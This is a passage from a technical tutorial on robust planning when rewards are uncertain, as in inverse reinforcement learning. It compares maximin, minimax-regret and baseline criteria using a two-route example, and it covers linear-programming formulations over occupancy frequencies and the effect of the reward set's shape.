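Some methods instead put the estimates directly into the constraints and rely on having enough data. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this works for their algorithm if some reward satisfies every constraint by a margin ξ. The amount of data it needs grows in proportion to 1/ξ². An exactly optimal demonstrator leaves no margin because no policy can do better, so the guarantee requires ε to be at least ξ.

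Komanduru and Honorio study an optimal demonstrator when the transition probabilities are estimated. They assume there is a reward, scaled so that the absolute values of its entries sum to 1, under which the demonstrator's action beats every alternative in every state by at least β. They then derive a number of samples sufficient to recover a reward that truly fits. For ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 0.1, a one-in-ten chance of reaching each state in one step and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 400 billion samples. Real problems may need far fewer, but that number is too large for a planner to get a proof this way in practice.

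### Choosing ε

In the two-route example, ε determines which candidate rewards count as consistent. Each candidate can be written as (1 − t)w1 + t·w2, with t between 0 and 1. Under this reward, the demonstrator's top route returns 100 − 30t and the bottom route returns 90. The demonstrator therefore falls short by 30t − 10 when that is positive, and the reward is consistent when 30t − 10 ≤ ε.

| ε | Consistent values of t | Worst return, top route | Worst return, bottom route |
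|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1/3 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 0 to 2/3 | 80 | 90 |
| 25 | 0 to 1 | 70 | 90 |

The top route's worst return is 90 − ε until ε reaches 20, when w2 becomes consistent and raising ε further adds no rewards to the set. So the two routes' worst returns tie at ε = 0, and a maximin agent takes the bottom route for any larger ε, even 0.01. This is an uncomfortable feature of the criterion, because at ε = 0.01 the switch improves the worst case by 0.01 but lowers the return by 10 if the true reward is w1.

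Setting ε too high leaves rewards in R that the evidence rules out, which makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. If ε is too low, R may exclude the true reward, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. For example, a planner who assumed ε = 10 would expect at least 80 from the top route but would get 70 if the truth were w2.

We can't tell from a demonstration that ε is too low, because a constant reward fits any demonstrator, however bad, at ε = 0. So ε has to be chosen some other way. Kim and colleagues suggest treating an unknown ε as a tuning parameter, starting with a mild value and lowering it while monitoring performance on held-out data and the size of the constraint violations. They call this a heuristic and list the need for it as a limitation. It also seems to assume a trustworthy measure of performance, which a planner with an uncertain reward doesn't have.

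The choice of ε also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing a reward by ten divides every shortfall by ten, so for any ε above zero, every reward function becomes consistent if it is scaled down enough. Kim and colleagues avoid this by making the entries of each reward add up to 1. Huang and colleagues mention another option, assuming that the demonstrator achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best return. That removes the dependence on scale, but it makes sense only if returns are positive.

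### When copying the demonstrator is already a maximin policy

The tie at ε = 0 was no accident. Suppose that the agent will act in the demonstrator's own environment, and that every reward in R puts the demonstrator within ε of optimal. Let r₀ be the reward in R under which π_E earns least. Then for any other policy π,

min over r in R of J(π, r) ≤ J(π, r₀) ≤ J(π_E, r₀) + ε = min over r in R of J(π_E, r) + ε

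The first step holds because the minimum over R can't exceed the value at one member of R. The second holds because r₀ is consistent, so π beats the demonstrator by at most ε under r₀. The last step follows from the choice of r₀.

When ε = 0, the demonstrator's policy is a maximin policy because no other policy has a better worst case. There may be other maximin policies, like the bottom route. This conclusion requires only that the demonstrator is optimal for every reward in R, so further evidence from comparisons or other demonstrators doesn't change it. When ε is above 0, robust planning can add at most ε to the worst-case return. In the two-route example, it adds exactly ε until ε reaches 20.

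Under this criterion, a planner who has a complete record of a flawless demonstrator and will face the same environment can just copy the demonstrator. Similarly, Lazzati and Metelli observe that much of the IRL literature ignores the ambiguity of rewards because its goal is imitation, for which every consistent reward works equally well. Worst-case planning helps only if the demonstrator is fallible, the data are incomplete or the environment changes. Incomplete data include recordings that miss rare situations, and comparisons without any demonstration.

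A change of environment is probably the most important of these. The middle step of the proof fails when the environment changes, because a policy that was best under r₀ in the old environment can be far from best under r₀ in the new one. Huang and colleagues ran all their experiments in environments different from the demonstrator's.

### Why the set needs a bound

Subtracting a large enough constant from a reward can make every policy's worst return arbitrarily low, as the first section explained. Lazzati and Metelli show in their paper on reward centroids that measuring regret instead doesn't solve this problem, even though constants cancel when regret is calculated as the best return possible under a reward minus the chosen policy's return.

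A simplified version of their example has two rooms. In the demonstrator's environment, both available actions keep the agent in the first room. In the new environment, one action keeps it there and the other moves it permanently to the second room. A reward of zero per step in the first room and k per step in the second fits the demonstration for any k, positive or negative, because the demonstrator could never reach the second room. If the agent always stays, its regret is γk/(1 − γ) for positive k, which grows without limit as k increases. If it has any chance of leaving, its regret grows without limit as k becomes more negative. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore infinite, so the criterion ranks them all equally.

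The usual remedy is to restrict each entry of the reward to a fixed range. Huang and colleagues keep each feature weight in [−1, 1], and Lazzati and Metelli keep rewards in [0, 1] in their robustness paper and in [−1, 1] in the other. In the two-room example with rewards in [−1, 1], the worst regret is finite but depends entirely on the limits the planner chose, because the demonstration gives no information about the second room.

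The cube looks neutral, and Lazzati and Metelli show that it isn't. They take an environment with two states. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2. In state 2 it has two actions, and both stay there. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral set of rewards would presumably make each of them optimal a quarter of the time. With γ close to 1, the policy that stays in state 1 and takes the first action in state 2 is optimal when

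r(1, stay) ≥ r(2, first) ≥ r(2, second)

The rewards in [−1, 1]⁴ that satisfy this take up 8/3 of the cube's volume of 16, or one sixth. In total, staying in state 1 is optimal for a third of the cube and leaving is optimal for two thirds, because state 2 offers two chances of a high reward and state 1 offers only one. Using the cube therefore amounts to assuming that states with more options are better. Lazzati and Metelli propose replacing it with a set that limits the values V(s) and the penalties A(s, a) instead of the rewards. This gives the deterministic policies equal volumes, but the volumes may not stay equal if the environment changes.

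A worst-case planner is affected by where the corners are, whereas volumes matter most when averaging over rewards. Like the box in the workshop example, the cube has a corner where every unfamiliar feature is as bad as possible at once. Its corners also depend on the units of measurement. If a feature is distance and its weight can go down to −1, measuring in metres instead of kilometres allows a penalty a thousand times as large for the same journey. The limit is also a factual claim that could be wrong. If stepping in lava is really worth −1000, an agent that allows for nothing worse than −1 has no valid guarantee near lava.

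Using estimated transition probabilities can also push a reward outside its bounds. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a case where a reward inside [−1, 1] fits the true environment, but applying the recipe above to the same V and A with the estimated probabilities gives a reward outside that range.

### When nothing fits

If no reward satisfies all the constraints, at least one of the assumptions behind them is false. A demonstrator may fall short of optimal by more than the stated ε, two people may want different things, or the features may leave out something that matters. The planner can't tell which from the empty set alone, but can raise ε until some reward fits and so learn how large a shortfall is needed to explain the data.

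But contradictory data often leave a set that isn't empty. The zero reward satisfies every demonstrator constraint with a fixed ε and every "at least as good" comparison, so a set built only from those is never empty. If one person prefers ω₁ to ω₂ and another prefers the reverse, the set keeps only the rewards that make the two equal. A set can become empty only if it includes a constraint that the zero reward violates, such as a statement that one trajectory is better by at least 5, or a share of judgements other than one half.

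A planner should therefore also check for collapse, where only constant rewards fit the data. Komanduru and Honorio describe a regime in which no reward except zero makes the demonstrator optimal, though strictly every constant reward does too. They warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities can push a problem on the border of this regime into it, and that no finite number of samples would be enough to prevent this.

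In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, an agent can stay where it is or move between two rooms, and the demonstrator always moves. If rewards depend only on the room, moving from the first room is optimal only if the second is at least as good to be in, and moving back is optimal only if the reverse holds, so the two rooms must have equal rewards. The square of possible rewards therefore shrinks to its diagonal, and every reward on the diagonal makes all behaviour equally good. The demonstrator may be wandering aimlessly, but a reward of 1 for each move and 0 for staying also explains the behaviour perfectly. The planner excluded that reward by assuming that rewards depend only on the room.

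## Deciding what the worst case is measured against

Even with R settled, the planner still has to decide what makes a result bad. A return of 70 could be a failure, or it could be the most that any policy can earn under that reward. Three criteria are in common use, and they all have the form

max over π of min over r in R of [ J(π, r) − b(r) ]

where b(r) is a benchmark, the return that counts as zero when r is the true reward. Maximin return has no benchmark, so b(r) = 0. Minimax regret uses the best return that any policy can get under r, and the baseline criterion uses the demonstrator's return under r. In the two-route example, this choice alone produces three different policies.

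### Maximin return

Setting b(r) = 0 gives the robust problem from the first section, max over π of min over r in R of J(π, r). Huang and colleagues use it because they want a guarantee of the agent's performance, and they are willing to let the agent depart from the demonstrator's behaviour to get one.

If the agent takes the top route with probability p, its expected return is 90 + 10p under w1, 90 − 20p under w2, and between the two under any mixture of these rewards. The worst case is therefore 90 − 20p, which is highest at p = 0, so randomizing can't improve on the bottom route's guaranteed 90.

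### Minimax regret

Savage proposed a different benchmark when reviewing Wald's book in 1951. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, explains the complaint: Wald had treated a low income as if it were a loss, but the two are the same only if the best available income is zero in every state of the world. Savage wanted to count only the part of a bad result that a better choice would have avoided, and later named it regret, though without much enthusiasm for the word. For rewards, the criterion is

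min over π of max over r in R of [ max over π′ of J(π′, r) − J(π, r) ]

If w1 is true, the best route returns 100 and the agent's regret is 10(1 − p). If w2 is true, the best route returns 90 and the regret is 20p. A mixture of the two rewards never gives more regret than the larger of these two values. Raising p lowers the regret under w1 and raises it under w2, so the policy that minimizes the largest regret makes the two equal, at p = 1/3, where the regret is 6.67.

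The strongest argument for minimax regret is a guarantee pointed out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012). If a policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward in R is the true one. A maximin policy has no such limit, because its guaranteed return may be far below what another policy could have earned.

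*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives a general formula for dividing a population between two medical treatments. Each treatment's share is proportional to the most that patients could lose by getting the other one. Here the agent could lose 20 by taking the top route and 10 by taking the bottom, so the shares are 1/3 for the top and 2/3 for the bottom. A health service can give a third of its patients one treatment, but an agent that makes only one trip has to choose a route at random with those probabilities. If it picks the top route and w2 is true, it loses 20, because 6.67 is only the expected loss. If the agent cannot randomize, minimizing the largest regret means taking the bottom route, which is also the maximin choice.

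Savage also saw regret as a way for a group to compromise. Suppose w1 and w2 are the goals of two people who share the agent. With p = 1/3, each expects to get 6.67 less than if the agent pursued only their own goal.

### The baseline criterion

Many planners already have a policy that works tolerably well, and their main worry is making things worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, have in mind a hospital or an investment firm whose managers won't deploy an untested policy without some assurance that it will do at least as well as the current one. They study uncertain transition probabilities. With uncertain rewards and the demonstrator's policy as the baseline, the same criterion becomes

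max over π of min over r in R of [ J(π, r) − J(π_E, r) ]

The best value can't be negative, because the demonstrator's policy scores zero. Any solution is therefore at least as good as the demonstrator under every reward in R.

In the two-route example, the agent's return minus the demonstrator's is −10(1 − p) under w1 and 20(1 − p) under w2. Both differences are 0 at p = 1, and the first is negative for any smaller p, so p = 1 maximizes the worst difference. The agent stays on the demonstrator's route, even though that route returns only 70 under w2.

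| Criterion | Probability of the top route | Return under w1 | Return under w2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 0 | 90 | 90 | Return of 90 |
| Minimax regret | 1/3 | 93.3 | 83.3 | Regret of 6.67 |
| Baseline | 1 | 100 | 70 | Difference of 0 |

The baseline criterion can select a policy that improves on the baseline instead of copying it. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the baseline earns 2 in one case and 1 in the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each alternative improves on the baseline in only one case, so neither guarantees an improvement. Choosing between them with a fair coin improves the expected return by ½ in both cases.

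They contrast their criterion with a common safety test, which accepts a new policy only if its worst return is at least as high as the baseline's best return. This test compares the two policies under different assumptions about the world, so in the two-route example it would reject the top route as a replacement for itself, because the route's worst return is 70 and its best is 100.

If the agent acts in the demonstrator's environment, the demonstrator is within ε of the best possible return under every reward in R, so the benchmarks for the regret and baseline criteria differ by at most ε. If the demonstrator is optimal, the two criteria are identical. They can differ greatly when the agent acts in a different environment.

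### Comparing returns needs a common zero

With γ = 0.9, adding 30 to every return under w2 is the same as adding 3 to the reward at every step, whatever the agent does. The routes then return 100 and 120 under w2 instead of 70 and 90. Someone whose goal is w2 still prefers the bottom route by the same margin.

However, the maximin policy switches from always taking the bottom route to always taking the top. The return is now 90 + 10p under w1 and 120 − 20p under w2, and the lower of these is highest at p = 1, where both equal 100. Adding a smaller amount c gives p = c/30, so a planner could get any mix of the two routes by choosing the constant. Regret and the baseline criterion are unaffected, because their benchmarks go up by the same amount.

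Behaviour can't tell us which constant is right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proves a version of this for two methods that infer a probability distribution over feature weights, one from a designer's draft reward function and one from demonstrations. If every feature vector in the training environment shifts by the same amount, the inferred distribution doesn't change. But the shift adds a different amount to the return under each candidate set of weights. For example, suppose w1 counts only one feature and w2 only another, and the top route scores 100 under w1 and 70 under w2, while the bottom route scores 90 under both. Measuring the second feature from a zero point 30 units lower raises the w2 scores to 100 for the top route and 120 for the bottom. This is the shift that moved the maximin agent from the bottom route to the top one.

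In the extreme, a single candidate reward can determine which policy is chosen. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider two options. The first yields 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, and the second yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second, which yields 1 more if the state is bad but 10 less if it is good. If every possible payoff in the bad state is below every possible payoff in the good state, as might happen with a recession and a boom, maximin always ignores the good state.

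The usual axioms don't justify this neglect. Milnor (1951) studied decision criteria through axioms in *Games Against Nature*, and he later gave a set of axioms that singles out maximin. Puppe and Schlag show that the proof relies on overlap between the payoffs in different states. Without overlap, a rule that depends only on the payoffs in the good state satisfies the same axioms.

### Comparing regrets needs a common scale

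Regret doesn't depend on where each reward's zero is set, but it still depends on the reward's units. Multiplying every return under w2 by 0.1 makes the routes return 7 and 9, without changing which route w2 prefers or which behaviour maximizes return. But the regret under w2 falls from 20p to 2p, which equals 10(1 − p) at p = 5/6. The agent that took the top route a third of the time now takes it five times out of six, because a mistake under w2 adds only a tenth as much regret as before.

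Puppe and Schlag make a related point about the axioms for regret. Regret uses only differences within a state, but it still requires payoffs to be comparable across states. Maximin also depends on the scale. If the returns under w1 are multiplied by 0.1 instead, they become 10 and 9, far below any return under w2, and the maximin agent switches to the top route.

Under the baseline criterion, changing the units of a reward doesn't change which policies are safe, because whether a policy does at least as well as the demonstrator under that reward doesn't depend on its units. But it can change which of the safe policies is chosen. In the example with the coin, multiplying the payoffs in the second case by 0.1 changes the best probabilities from ½ each to 1/11 for the first alternative and 10/11 for the second.

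The random-mistake model from the previous section seems to provide a scale, but only in units of λ, which the planner must assume. If w1 and w2 come from two people with different error rates, one unit may not mean the same thing for both.

If each reward is rescaled so that its best route is worth 1 and its worst 0, maximin and regret agree, and both choose each route half the time. This policy differs from the one either criterion chose with the original rewards. Rescaling discards the information that a mistake under w2 loses twice as much reward as one under w1, so it makes the policy worse if that difference was meaningful.

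Another option is to fix two reference outcomes, for example by requiring every reward in R to give 0 for staying in the charging dock all day and 1 for completing a delivery. This sets the zero and the scale, but a different pair of outcomes can lead to a different policy. The planner needs a reason from outside the demonstrations for choosing a particular pair. Limiting rewards to a range such as [−1, 1], as in the previous section, is a cruder way of making the same kind of choice.

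### Is maximin too cautious?

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic". His objection was mainly that a maximin agent can end up acting as if it knew nothing, however much it could learn. In the example of the two routes, suppose the agent could find out before setting off whether w1 or w2 is true. It would get 100 under w1 and 90 under w2. Its worst case would still be 90, so the information has no value under the maximin criterion. An agent that minimizes regret would give up as much as 6.67 for the same information, because knowing the answer removes all regret.

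Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes that a maximin rule for choosing between two treatments ignores the data from a randomized trial, while the minimax-regret rule is usually close to picking whichever treatment did better in the trial. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) adds that maximin can rate all decision rules as equally good. It also shows that, for some sampling designs, regret can be uninformative too when the goal is a quantile of the outcomes instead of their mean.

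Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that regret has the same flaw as maximin, because there are relevant experiments that a regret-minimizing agent would never pay for. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, finds this less damaging than it seems. In some problems no experiment has any value to a maximin agent, but one can always devise an experiment that a regret-minimizing agent would pay for. Even agents who maximize expected utility refuse to pay for some relevant experiments.

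In robotics the complaint is more practical. Brown and colleagues warn that looking only at unlikely disasters can produce a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They think that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A car that sees a strange object in the road should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuuming robot that meets a new floor pattern has much less to fear. (Their own method uses probabilities to weigh average performance against bad cases.)

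One argument for guaranteeing a minimum outcome is that some losses are irreversible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. Driving into the lava would destroy the robot, so it could not make up for the mistake with later successes.

Regret does not always reflect this, because a drop from 100 to 90 counts the same as a drop from 10 to 0. Suppose a cautious option returns 89 under one candidate reward and 10 under another, while a bold option returns 100 under the first and 0 under the second, where 0 means the robot is destroyed. The cautious option has a maximum regret of 11 and the bold one 10, so an agent that minimizes maximum regret chooses the bold option with probability 11/21, slightly more than half. A maximin agent always chooses the cautious option.

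A defender of regret could answer that the reward is wrong, and that if destruction is so terrible, it should count as −1000. The regret-minimizing agent would then choose the bold option only about 1% of the time. This is fair, but it requires the planner to know roughly how bad destruction is. Maximin gives the same answer here whether destruction counts as 0, −1000 or anything else below 10, so the planner needs to know only that destruction is worse than the alternative. That is often all anyone can say with confidence about a disaster that no demonstrator has been near.

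So the charge of excessive caution seems right for tasks where mistakes do little harm or the agent can recover, and much weaker where mistakes can't be undone. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) accurately describes maximin as "intentionally ultra-conservative", but some tasks warrant that much caution.

### What regret gives up

Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954, that under minimax regret, adding an option the agent doesn't take can change its choice among the others. For example, a third route might return 0 under w1 and 95 under w2. The demonstrator's shortfall under w2 would then be 25, still within ε. The third route is too risky to use, but it raises the best possible return under w2, so the top route's regret there grows from 20 to 25 and the bottom route's from 0 to 5. The minimax-regret probability of taking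 the top route falls from 1/3 to 1/6, while the maximin and baseline policies stay the same.

Chernoff considered this a serious defect. Manski replies that it matters only if it leads to bad decisions, and that when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option does at least as well in every state. The group interpretation also makes the behaviour less strange, because adding a route that one person likes gives that person more to complain about.

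Puppe and Schlag prove that, with overlapping payoffs and a few basic axioms, maximin is the only criterion whose rankings stay the same both when new options are added and when every option is mixed with the same fixed payoff. Maximin rankings can change when the added payoff differs between states, so no criterion that satisfies the basic axioms has rankings that stay the same under both new options and shifts that differ between states. The baseline criterion achieves both by giving one policy a special status, which violates the symmetry axiom.

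Regret has gained support from work on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, under certain changes in the distribution of environments, policies that nearly maximize average return can still fail this way, while any policy that nearly minimizes the largest expected regret avoids it. The paper considers the worst case over environments rather than rewards, so its result supports regret as a training objective but does not settle how to compare candidate rewards.

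By 1961 Savage had given up on the minimax theory of statistics, which he called an "acknowledged failure," and had turned to subjective probabilities.

### Which criterion for which task

All three policies in the two-route example are defensible, since none does at least as well as another under both rewards. Manski says a planner can call such choices reasonable but not optimal. Lazzati and Metelli choose the loss to suit the purpose. For planning, they use regret. For imitation, they use the absolute difference between the agent's return and the demonstrator's, so doing better than the demonstrator also counts as an error. Under w2, the bottom route is the better one, but its error by this measure is 20.

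Maximin suits tasks where a given return means the same thing under every candidate reward, as when returns are amounts of money, and where falling below some level would be irreversible. It is a poor choice if the zero point of each reward is arbitrary, because the worst-case return it maximizes is then arbitrary too.

Regret is better for an agent acting in a new environment where nobody has a policy they trust, provided the planner can justify putting the possible rewards on a common scale. The largest regret also measures how much the planner could gain by learning more about the reward, and Regan and Boutilier use it to choose what to ask the user.

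The baseline criterion fits a planner who has an acceptable policy and wants to improve it without risk. Brown and colleagues recommend it when a good baseline is available, and some forms of apprenticeship learning are based on the same idea. The guarantee is weak if the baseline is poor, and the baseline policy also has to make sense where the agent will act. For example, a recording of someone taking the top route doesn't help in a place that has no top route.

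Whichever criterion the planner picks, even the best achievable worst case may be unacceptable. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the data then don't narrow down the reward enough to ensure an acceptable result, and that the planner must collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

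## Computing the worst-case policy

A policy is hard to optimize directly because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits all the others. It is much easier to optimize over the occupancy frequencies d, because the return d·r and the conditions that determine which frequencies are possible are both linear in d.

### A linear program over occupancy frequencies

An agent is in a state either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere. With ρ(s) again standing for the probability of starting in s, this gives one flow constraint per state:

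Σ_a d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these constraints are the occupancy frequencies of some policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σ_{a′} d(s, a′). The planner can therefore solve for d and then compute the policy from it.

If R is a list of K candidate rewards r₁, …, r_K, the robust problem becomes a linear program, as Grand-Clément shows:

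maximize t subject to d·r_i ≥ t for i = 1, …, K, the flow constraints and d ≥ 0

This problem has one more variable and K more constraints than ordinary planning. Adding mixtures of the candidate rewards to R does not change any policy's worst-case return, because a policy's return under a mixture is never below its lowest return under the rewards in that mixture.

The left-or-right example from the first section has one state and γ = 0.9, so its flow constraint is d(left) + d(right) = 1 + 0.9 [d(left) + d(right)]. The two frequencies therefore add up to 10. The candidate rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the constraints d(left) ≥ t and d(right) ≥ t. The largest possible t is 5, reached when both frequencies are 5.

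Usually R comes as a list of inequalities, c_j·r ≥ h_j for j = 1, …, m. If they keep r bounded, the set is a polytope, and it may have too many corners to list. Separate limits on 50 rewards already make a box with 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵. Linear programming duality gets around this. Multiply each inequality by a number y_j ≥ 0 and add them up. If the multipliers satisfy Σ_j y_j c_j = d, the total is

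d·r ≥ Σ_j y_j h_j

which is a guarantee for the policy with frequencies d. The duality theorem says that the best guarantee of this kind equals the policy's worst-case return. So the planner can solve for d and y together, maximizing Σ_j y_j h_j, and the program remains linear.

Suppose the planner knows only that neither reward in the left-or-right example is negative and that they add up to at least 1. If a policy has frequencies 7 for left and 3 for right, adding three copies of r(left) + r(right) ≥ 1 to four copies of r(left) ≥ 0 gives 7r(left) + 3r(right) ≥ 3, so its return is at least 3. If both frequencies are 5, five copies of r(left) + r(right) ≥ 1 guarantee a return of at least 5.

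The constraint that a demonstrator is within ε of optimal also fits into this program, using the short list of inequalities with the extra variables v(s). But if the only other constraint keeps every reward in [−1, 1], a constant reward of −1 is allowed, because it fits any demonstration. With γ = 0.9, this reward gives every policy a return of −10, the lowest possible within those limits. Every policy then has the same worst case, so maximin doesn't favor any of them.

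To avoid the problem, the planner can fix the zero point of the reward with a reference outcome, or use the regret or baseline criterion, in which constants cancel. (Tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal are different, because a constant reward of −1 then favours short routes, and a demonstrator who takes a long detour can rule it out.) The baseline criterion is no harder to compute than maximin. When the agent acts in the demonstrator's environment, the planner replaces d·r with (d − d_E)·r.

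### Which policies the planner has to consider

The program is restricted to stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Letting the policy also depend on past states and actions would not improve the worst-case return. The occupancy frequencies of a policy with memory satisfy the same flow constraints, and the formula above turns them into a stationary policy with the same frequencies. The two policies therefore have the same return under every reward in R.

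Memory of past rewards is different. Observing them raised the expected return from 5 to 9.5 in the left-or-right example, but this advantage disappears when R is closed, bounded and convex. The reason is a minimax theorem:

max over π of min over r in R of J(π, r) = min over r in R of max over π of J(π, r)

The right-hand side implies that R contains a reward r\* under which even the best policy earns only the robust value, so observing rewards can't help an agent that faces r\*. When R is not convex and the agent can observe rewards, planning becomes a partially observable problem whose hidden state is the true reward. Such problems are hard to solve, so McMahan, Gordon and Blum ruled out observation in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*.

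These arguments all hold without rectangularity. Without it, however, the best action in a state can depend on where the agent might have started. The trader with the ice cream and the umbrellas is an example, if we treat the expected takings as the uncertain rewards. A trader who chooses between the two pitches by tossing a coin should sell umbrellas half the time at pitch B, because umbrella sales hedge the ice cream sales. A trader who is certain to start at B has no ice cream sales to hedge and should stay idle, despite having the same choices and facing the same uncertainty there. Dynamic programming can't produce this difference, because it assigns each state one value regardless of how the agent got there.

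The best policy may, however, need to randomize. Grand-Clément notes that practitioners may find this hard to accept, in medicine for example. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) shows this with a construction that we can describe as a delivery problem.

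A firm has n warehouses and receives one order, which could be any of 3n types with known probabilities. It earns 1 for sending the order to a working warehouse, but one warehouse may be flooded, and an order sent there earns nothing. The worst case is a flood at the warehouse the policy is most likely to use, so the firm wants to make all n equally likely. If it may randomize, it can pick a warehouse uniformly at random, whatever the order's type, and guarantee an expected 1 − 1/n. If each type must always go to the same warehouse, matching that guarantee requires dividing the types into n groups with exactly equal total probability. In general this is the 3-Partition problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is hard even though the decision takes only two steps and only one reward can deviate, so the hardness doesn't require a long horizon or a complicated set of possible rewards.

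For this two-step case, Wu and colleagues give a fast algorithm that always achieves nearly a fifth of the best deterministic guarantee. For longer problems, they prove that no fast algorithm can always achieve any fixed fraction of that guarantee, unless P = NP. A planner who must avoid randomization should therefore expect either a slow search or a policy of unknown quality.

The tractability also disappears if the transition probabilities are uncertain along with the rewards and the rewards depend on the next state. The expected reward is then a sum of probabilities times rewards, and the adversary chooses both. Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst case can be NP-hard even for a fixed policy and a convex s-rectangular set. In the proof, which Grand-Clément found with ChatGPT, the agent makes a single move to one of n places, with probabilities x that the adversary chooses. The rewards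 for arriving are linear in x, with coefficients given by a network connecting the places. The return is −xᵀAx, where A records which places are connected, and its lowest value is −1 + 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of places that are all connected to each other. Finding that group is a classic hard problem. Dynamic programming can still handle a closed, bounded and convex s-rectangular set of rewards and transitions if the rewards do not depend on the next state.

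### How the shape of the set changes the policy

A box-shaped reward set gives the agent no reason to hedge, but other shapes can. Suppose that R contains every reward within a distance κ of an estimate r₀:

R = { r : ‖r − r₀‖ ≤ κ }

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst case for a policy with frequencies d is

min over r in R of d·r = d·r₀ − κ‖d‖

and the reward that attains it is r₀ − κ d/‖d‖. The adversary takes most from the state-action pairs that the agent uses most. For a given total, ‖d‖ is smallest when the frequencies are spread evenly, so the penalty pushes the agent to spread its visits. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove this and extend it to other measures of distance, each of which gives a different penalty.

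To see the differences, take the one-state problem again, with estimated rewards of 1 for left and 0.9 for right.

| What the planner allows for | Penalty | Best chance of going left | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Each reward off by up to 0.5 | 0.5 × sum of frequencies | 1 | 5 |
| Euclidean distance up to 0.5 | 0.5 × length of d | 4/7 | 6 |
| Errors adding up to at most 0.5 | 0.5 × largest frequency | 1/2 | 7 |

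In the second row the penalty is 5 whatever the agent does, so it acts as if the estimates were exact. In the third row the worst reward for the best policy is 0.6 for either action, because the adversary takes 0.4 from left and 0.3 from right. The robust policy is always optimal for this worst reward r\*, but running an ordinary solver on r\* may not find it, because other policies can be optimal too. Under (0.6, 0.6) every policy is optimal, so the solver could return "always left", which guarantees 5 instead of 6, or "always right", which guarantees only 4.

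Penalties of this kind are called regularization in machine learning, where they discourage extreme solutions. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for random action choices, mainly to encourage exploration. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that maximizing any concave objective over occupancy frequencies is equivalent to planning against an adversary who picks the reward and is penalized for the choice. For the entropy bonus in the soft actor-critic algorithm, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially as the adversary lowers the reward further below its given value.

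This explains why regularized agents often cope well with altered rewards, but an entropy bonus is still no substitute for a set of rewards consistent with the data. The bonus protects against a set of rewards near the given one, and that set depends on a penalty that nobody derived from evidence. If a demonstration leaves open whether a floor pattern is worth −1 or 0, a planner needs protection against that specific uncertainty. Deriving the penalty from the data provides this protection, which a penalty chosen for convenience would provide only by chance.

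The equivalence is still useful for computation. For s-rectangular reward sets, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that policy iteration, a standard planning method, converges as fast on the robust problem as on an ordinary one. Dynamic programming fails for a ball that links all the states, because improving the action in one state changes the penalty everywhere. Gadot and colleagues use gradient steps instead. They compute d for the current policy, find the worst reward from the formula above, improve the policy slightly under that reward, and repeat. The gap to the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

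Gadot and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a four-legged robot walk. They penalized the agents for being in one range of positions during training, then changed the range for testing. When the new range differed a lot from the training range, the robust agents did better than agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. They also did better than agents trained on many randomly altered rewards, although those agents had seen more of the possible changes. The robust agents even did better on the unaltered reward, where a pure worst-case method should have no advantage. Gadot and colleagues point out that regularization is known to help average performance, so part of the gain may have little to do with robustness.

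### Planning with nothing but a solver

A linear program needs a variable for every state-action pair and a table of all transition probabilities. In a large problem, the planner may have only a solver, meaning any method that takes a reward function and returns a good policy for it. Huang and colleagues show that an exact solver is enough to compute a maximin policy in polynomial time if the reward is a weighted sum of k features.

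Their main tool is a separation oracle. This is a procedure that takes a point and either confirms that it lies in a convex set or returns an inequality that every member of the set satisfies and the point violates. For the consistent set, the oracle takes some weights w′ and runs the solver on them. Let μ′ be the feature expectations of the policy that comes back. If this policy beats the demonstrator by more than ε under w′, then w′ is not consistent, and the oracle returns

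w·μ_E ≥ w·μ′ − ε

Otherwise it accepts w′. In the two-route example with ε = 10, when the oracle tests w2, the solver returns the bottom route, which beats the top route by 20. The oracle rejects w2 and returns the condition that the bottom route may be better by at most 10. That condition alone narrows the candidates to the correct set, the mixtures with at most two thirds of w2.

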